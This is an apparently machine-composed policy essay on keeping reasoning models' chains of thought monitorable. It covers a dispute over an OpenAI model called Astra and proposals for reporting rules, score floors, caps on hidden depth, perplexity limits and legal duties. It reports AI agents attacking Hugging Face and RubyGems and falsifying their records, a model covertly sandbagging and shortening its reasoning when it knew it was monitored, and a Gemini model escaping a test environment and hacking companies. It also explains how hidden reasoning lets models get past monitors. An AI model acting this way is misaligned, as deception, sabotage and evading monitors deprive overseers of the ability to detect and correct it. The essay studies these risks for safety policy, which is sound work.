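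Reasoning models do better than this simple calculation suggests, because they often correct their mistakes. But the corrections add tokens, which take still more compute. Lanham already recognised that a shallower model would not be competitive if its written reasoning did not make up for the lost depth.

The cost calculation leaves out one advantage of small models. They can do less without writing, so they are less able to form a plan that never appears in the text. This is close to Christiano's premise about weaker individual models. This advantage holds even if the monitor catches no larger a share of the misbehaviour it could have seen.

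### Skills that move into the weights

The advantage may not last, because developers train new models on the reasoning of old ones. Suppose each generation needs half as many tokens as the last for the same task. After three generations, the small model's 15,000 tokens fall to 1,875, fewer than the large model originally wrote, at a price of 375 units. The developer has strong commercial reasons to do this, and the overseer loses most of the text that the company once paid extra for.

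Harder tasks would still require long reasoning, so the text would still show how a model handles whatever is newest and most difficult for it. The first skills to disappear from the text would be familiar ones. These could well include recognising a test or spotting a loophole, because models encounter both so often in training.

A developer could slow this down by leaving reasoning text out of its training data, though that would probably reduce capability somewhat. It can also keep its models' raw chains of thought from competitors. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning, and only secondarily to stop others from training on it. But hidden reasoning is harder for outsiders to check, so a developer that hides it is also asking the public to trust the developer's own account of it.

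### The dispute of September 2026

When OpenAI released Astra, its researchers accepted that readable reasoning was becoming less reliable. People disagreed about how much developers should give up to keep reasoning readable, and how much to rely on it.

Pachocki argues for preserving visible reasoning because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models carry over what they learned in training to new situations. Without such a theory, the ability to check whether alignment methods work is arguably more important than the methods themselves. Leaving the chain of thought unsupervised during training lets OpenAI "monitor exactly the capability increase from reasoning". Pachocki does not expect the chain of thought to reveal tendencies that a model can act on without reasoning in text.

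This precisely states the case for capability from text, which is that the process that adds the capability also produces evidence about it. The word "exactly" is too strong, because many written steps have no effect on the answer and many hints go unmentioned. But capability in the weights doesn't automatically come with comparable evidence.

After the first reports about Astra, Ryan Greenblatt thought its design might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt was mainly concerned that models that reason almost entirely in internal vectors would follow. Greenblatt had just helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, relying heavily on the agents' reasoning, and warned that agents with extensive hidden reasoning could have planned a much more elaborate falsification of their records without leaving the plan in the text.

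Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, rejected the idea that interpretability makes readable reasoning unnecessary and called the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability. This view carries some weight because Nanda's own field would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Nanda was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but was worried that developers would keep adding loops.

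Joshua Achiam of OpenAI disagreed. Achiam considered past efforts to protect the chain of thought worthwhile but thought it had always been too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard. Achiam argued that strategies that assume people will always be able to read it will eventually fail, and that coordinating the whole industry around such a brittle technique is bad strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break something useful before there is a replacement. Shavit added that nobody has to trust the technique blindly, because researchers have developed ways to measure how far it can be relied on.

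An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" agreed with Achiam and described readable reasoning as at best a by-product of current training methods. Roon argued that every forward pass already involves hidden computation, so developers should preserve monitorability itself, by whatever means. Roon also predicted that within a year, monitors based on interpretability would be at least as good as those that read the chain of thought.

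Greenblatt doubted that strong interpretability methods would be working by then, and pointed out that they could overtake CoT monitors simply because the text becomes less useful for monitoring. Suppose a CoT monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour in today's model and 50% in next year's, while a monitor of internal activity catches 60% in both. Roon's prediction would come true, but the overseer would catch only 60% of misbehaviour, down from 90%. A fair test would compare the new method with CoT monitors at their best.

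Achiam's criticism applies to a developer that treats a clean chain of thought as proof of safety or neglects other methods because this one still works, but not to one that keeps its models' reasoning readable while it builds a replacement. Probes and translated activations have produced promising results, but mostly on planted defects and in case studies, so the evidence currently favours Nanda and Shavit. Developers have good reason to prefer readable reasoning for now, and to make moderate sacrifices for it where their agents could do serious harm.

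Achiam and roon have a stronger argument about how to write the rules. A rule that requires monitorability, rather than readable text specifically, would let developers switch to a better technique if reasoning in text becomes outdated.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI has made the most detailed public commitments. It tries not to supervise its models' reasoning, and since GPT-5.4 Thinking it has published their CoT controllability, as The Decoder reported. In Astra's system card, it promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a limit, which it did not quantify, unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. OpenAI also concedes there that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly, so the limit must allow monitoring even weaker than this.

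A company that sets its own unpublished limit can change it after seeing a new model's results. Several people therefore asked for a joint commitment. Tomek Korbak wanted leading developers to agree never to train a large recurrent model or any other kind that people cannot monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to help set an industry-wide standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

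Others wanted outside oversight of the companies. The policy analyst Dean Ball complained that people were arguing about Astra's architecture on social media with almost no reliable information, as if investors had to debate a company's finances without audited accounts. He called for laws that establish independent audits and technical assessments. Pachocki likewise wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

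### Reporting and a minimum standard

The proposals differ in what they would restrict and in how easily an outsider could tell whether a developer complies.

| Option | What it would bind | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting monitorability | What a developer discloses | Repeat the tests with access to the raw chains of thought |
| A floor on monitorability | Use of a model that scores too low | Run unpublished tests with known misbehaviour |
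| A cap on unwritten depth | The architecture, before training | Calculate the depth from the model's code |
| A limit tied to perplexity | How far pretraining may go before oversight improves | Measure the loss on a shared, secret text |
| Legal duties | Companies that would not volunteer | Audits, inspection of records and penalties |

Reporting monitorability is the least controversial option. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk given before Astra, Korbak (2025) said that most policy interventions involve complex trade-offs, but saw no significant downside to measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions about training and release. In their 2025 position paper, Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues had asked developers to evaluate and report it. According to TNW, developers file this information with the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose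 models, under the European code of practice for such models.

Shared tests would make these reports comparable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite, along with code for its main score, g-mean². This score combines recall and the false positive rate in the same way as Xiong and colleagues' score.

Outsiders also need the raw chains of thought and enough time. Even UK AISI, a government institute working with OpenAI, could not complete its tests of how well monitors can oversee Astra on agentic tasks. draganover wants developers to publish the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT time horizons. Unlike reports on finished models, this would let readers estimate what the next model can do without written reasoning soon after it is pretrained.

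Reporting a bad result does not oblige a developer to act on it. A minimum score would, for example by barring the release of a model that scores below 0.7. The minimum should also apply to models used inside the company, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

A simple average can hide a low score on one type of misbehaviour. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on three types and 0.35 on sandbagging. Its average is 0.80, so it would pass, even though monitors miss much of its sandbagging, which is where they most need its reasoning. Requiring a minimum score for each type of misbehaviour would prevent this. The tests should also include cases in which the model knows about the monitor, because Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately when it was misbehaving and knew a monitor was reading. Monitors that could also see its actions remained reliable, according to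 Korbak.

Sampling error is another difficulty. If a monitor catches 160 out of 200 misbehaving runs, its true recall could be from about 74% to 86%, so a model near the floor could pass or fail by luck. OpenAI also points out that better-aligned models will misbehave less often in tests, which leaves fewer cases for measuring recall.

A floor would also give developers a reason to train for the score, which could make the reasoning less honest. Evaluators could check for this with measures that do not depend on catching misbehaviour. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes three such measures, which use changes in the probability of a model's answer to detect problems such as encoded reasoning and reasoning that bypasses the text. A model that passes the floor but fails these checks would warrant further investigation.

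### A cap on unwritten depth

A cap on depth would apply before training begins, when a developer can still change the design. It is also the easiest option to verify. An auditor could run a program on the model's code to measure its depth, then publish that number without revealing how the architecture works.

A cap of 34,000 would be at least twice the depth of every open-weight reasoning model that Sheffield and colleagues examined. If depth grows as slowly as they expect, the cap would barely affect ordinary transformers for several years. But it would stop a developer from running the deepest of those models more than twice per token and rule out designs that feed internal vectors back for thousands of rounds.

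Now is a good time to cap the depth of hidden reasoning, because developers have not yet built their products around very deep hidden reasoning. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, warned that agents which communicate in internal vectors might become so efficient that developers would lose a lot by returning to ordinary language. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* notes that researchers have worked much less on keeping such designs from becoming the norm than on countering other threats to readable reasoning, perhaps because it is unclear what technical work would help.

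Even under the cap, however, better pretraining can let a model do more within the same number of steps, and training can teach it to write less. If OpenAI is right that its use of recurrent depth had little effect on Astra's monitorability, a cap would have prevented little of the decline. It is more useful for preventing a much worse loss in the future.

### A limit tied to perplexity

Limiting perplexity would act directly on capability in the weights. Pachocki proposed common perplexity limits that developers would promise not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to CoT monitors. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a decline in log-perplexity of 0.156 a year. At that rate, models would enter this range about five months after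 one reaches 0.76, so developers would have to agree quickly.

Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR staff member who was not convinced that perplexity is the right measure but considered it much better than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on loss would account for these gains, unlike the training-compute thresholds in current laws.

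Comparing companies is harder. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 700 on the same text, but one tokenizer cuts it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so a limit of 0.65 would stop only the second company. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this, since both models would have a loss of 0.175 per character on a text of 4,000 characters.

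The test text would still have to be the same for every developer and stay out of the training data. An independent body could keep it secret and run the measurements. Developers would then have to give that body access to unreleased models, and possibly to models still in training.

O'Shei's more basic objection is that developers cannot tell from perplexity what an agent will do with access to real systems. O'Shei would prefer checkpoints that test in isolated environments whether a model completes tasks, stays within its access limits and behaves safely. These tests measure something closer to the actual harm, but developers can run them only once a model can act, and the model may recognise them as tests. Perplexity would be more useful for deciding when to require these tests than for deciding whether a model has passed.

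The milestone would need to be defined as carefully as the limit. "A successor to CoT monitors" could mean a method that works on a few planted defects or one that reliably catches misbehaviour nobody planted. If companies are allowed to decide for themselves whether they have reached the milestone, the limit will constrain them very little.

### Legal duties

Any of these measures could begin as a voluntary agreement, but only a law can bind a company that refuses to join. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter argue for accountability partly on the basis of how many incidents became public in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they cite an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents that ran commands on outside servers, and a Gemini model that broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies. When an agent harms somebody outside the company that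 runs it, the victim has no contract under which to demand the agent's reasoning.

The EU's code of practice is a partial solution. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers report their findings to the AI Office, which can ask questions about them. Reporting does not by itself set a minimum level of monitorability, and any weaknesses in a developer's own tests carry over to a filing based on them.

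A duty to preserve evidence would be easier to define than a floor. A law could require developers to keep the raw reasoning, actions and messages of powerful agents for a set period, and to give independent investigators access to them after a serious incident. Auditors could check compliance by requesting the complete records of randomly chosen past runs. The duty would prevent developers from quietly discarding the reasoning, though it would not make the reasoning more candid.

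The law would cover capability in the weights as well only if it required developers to preserve the model itself. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have used controlled access to the weights behind most of the agents to examine the activations where the written reasoning left the agents' motives unclear.
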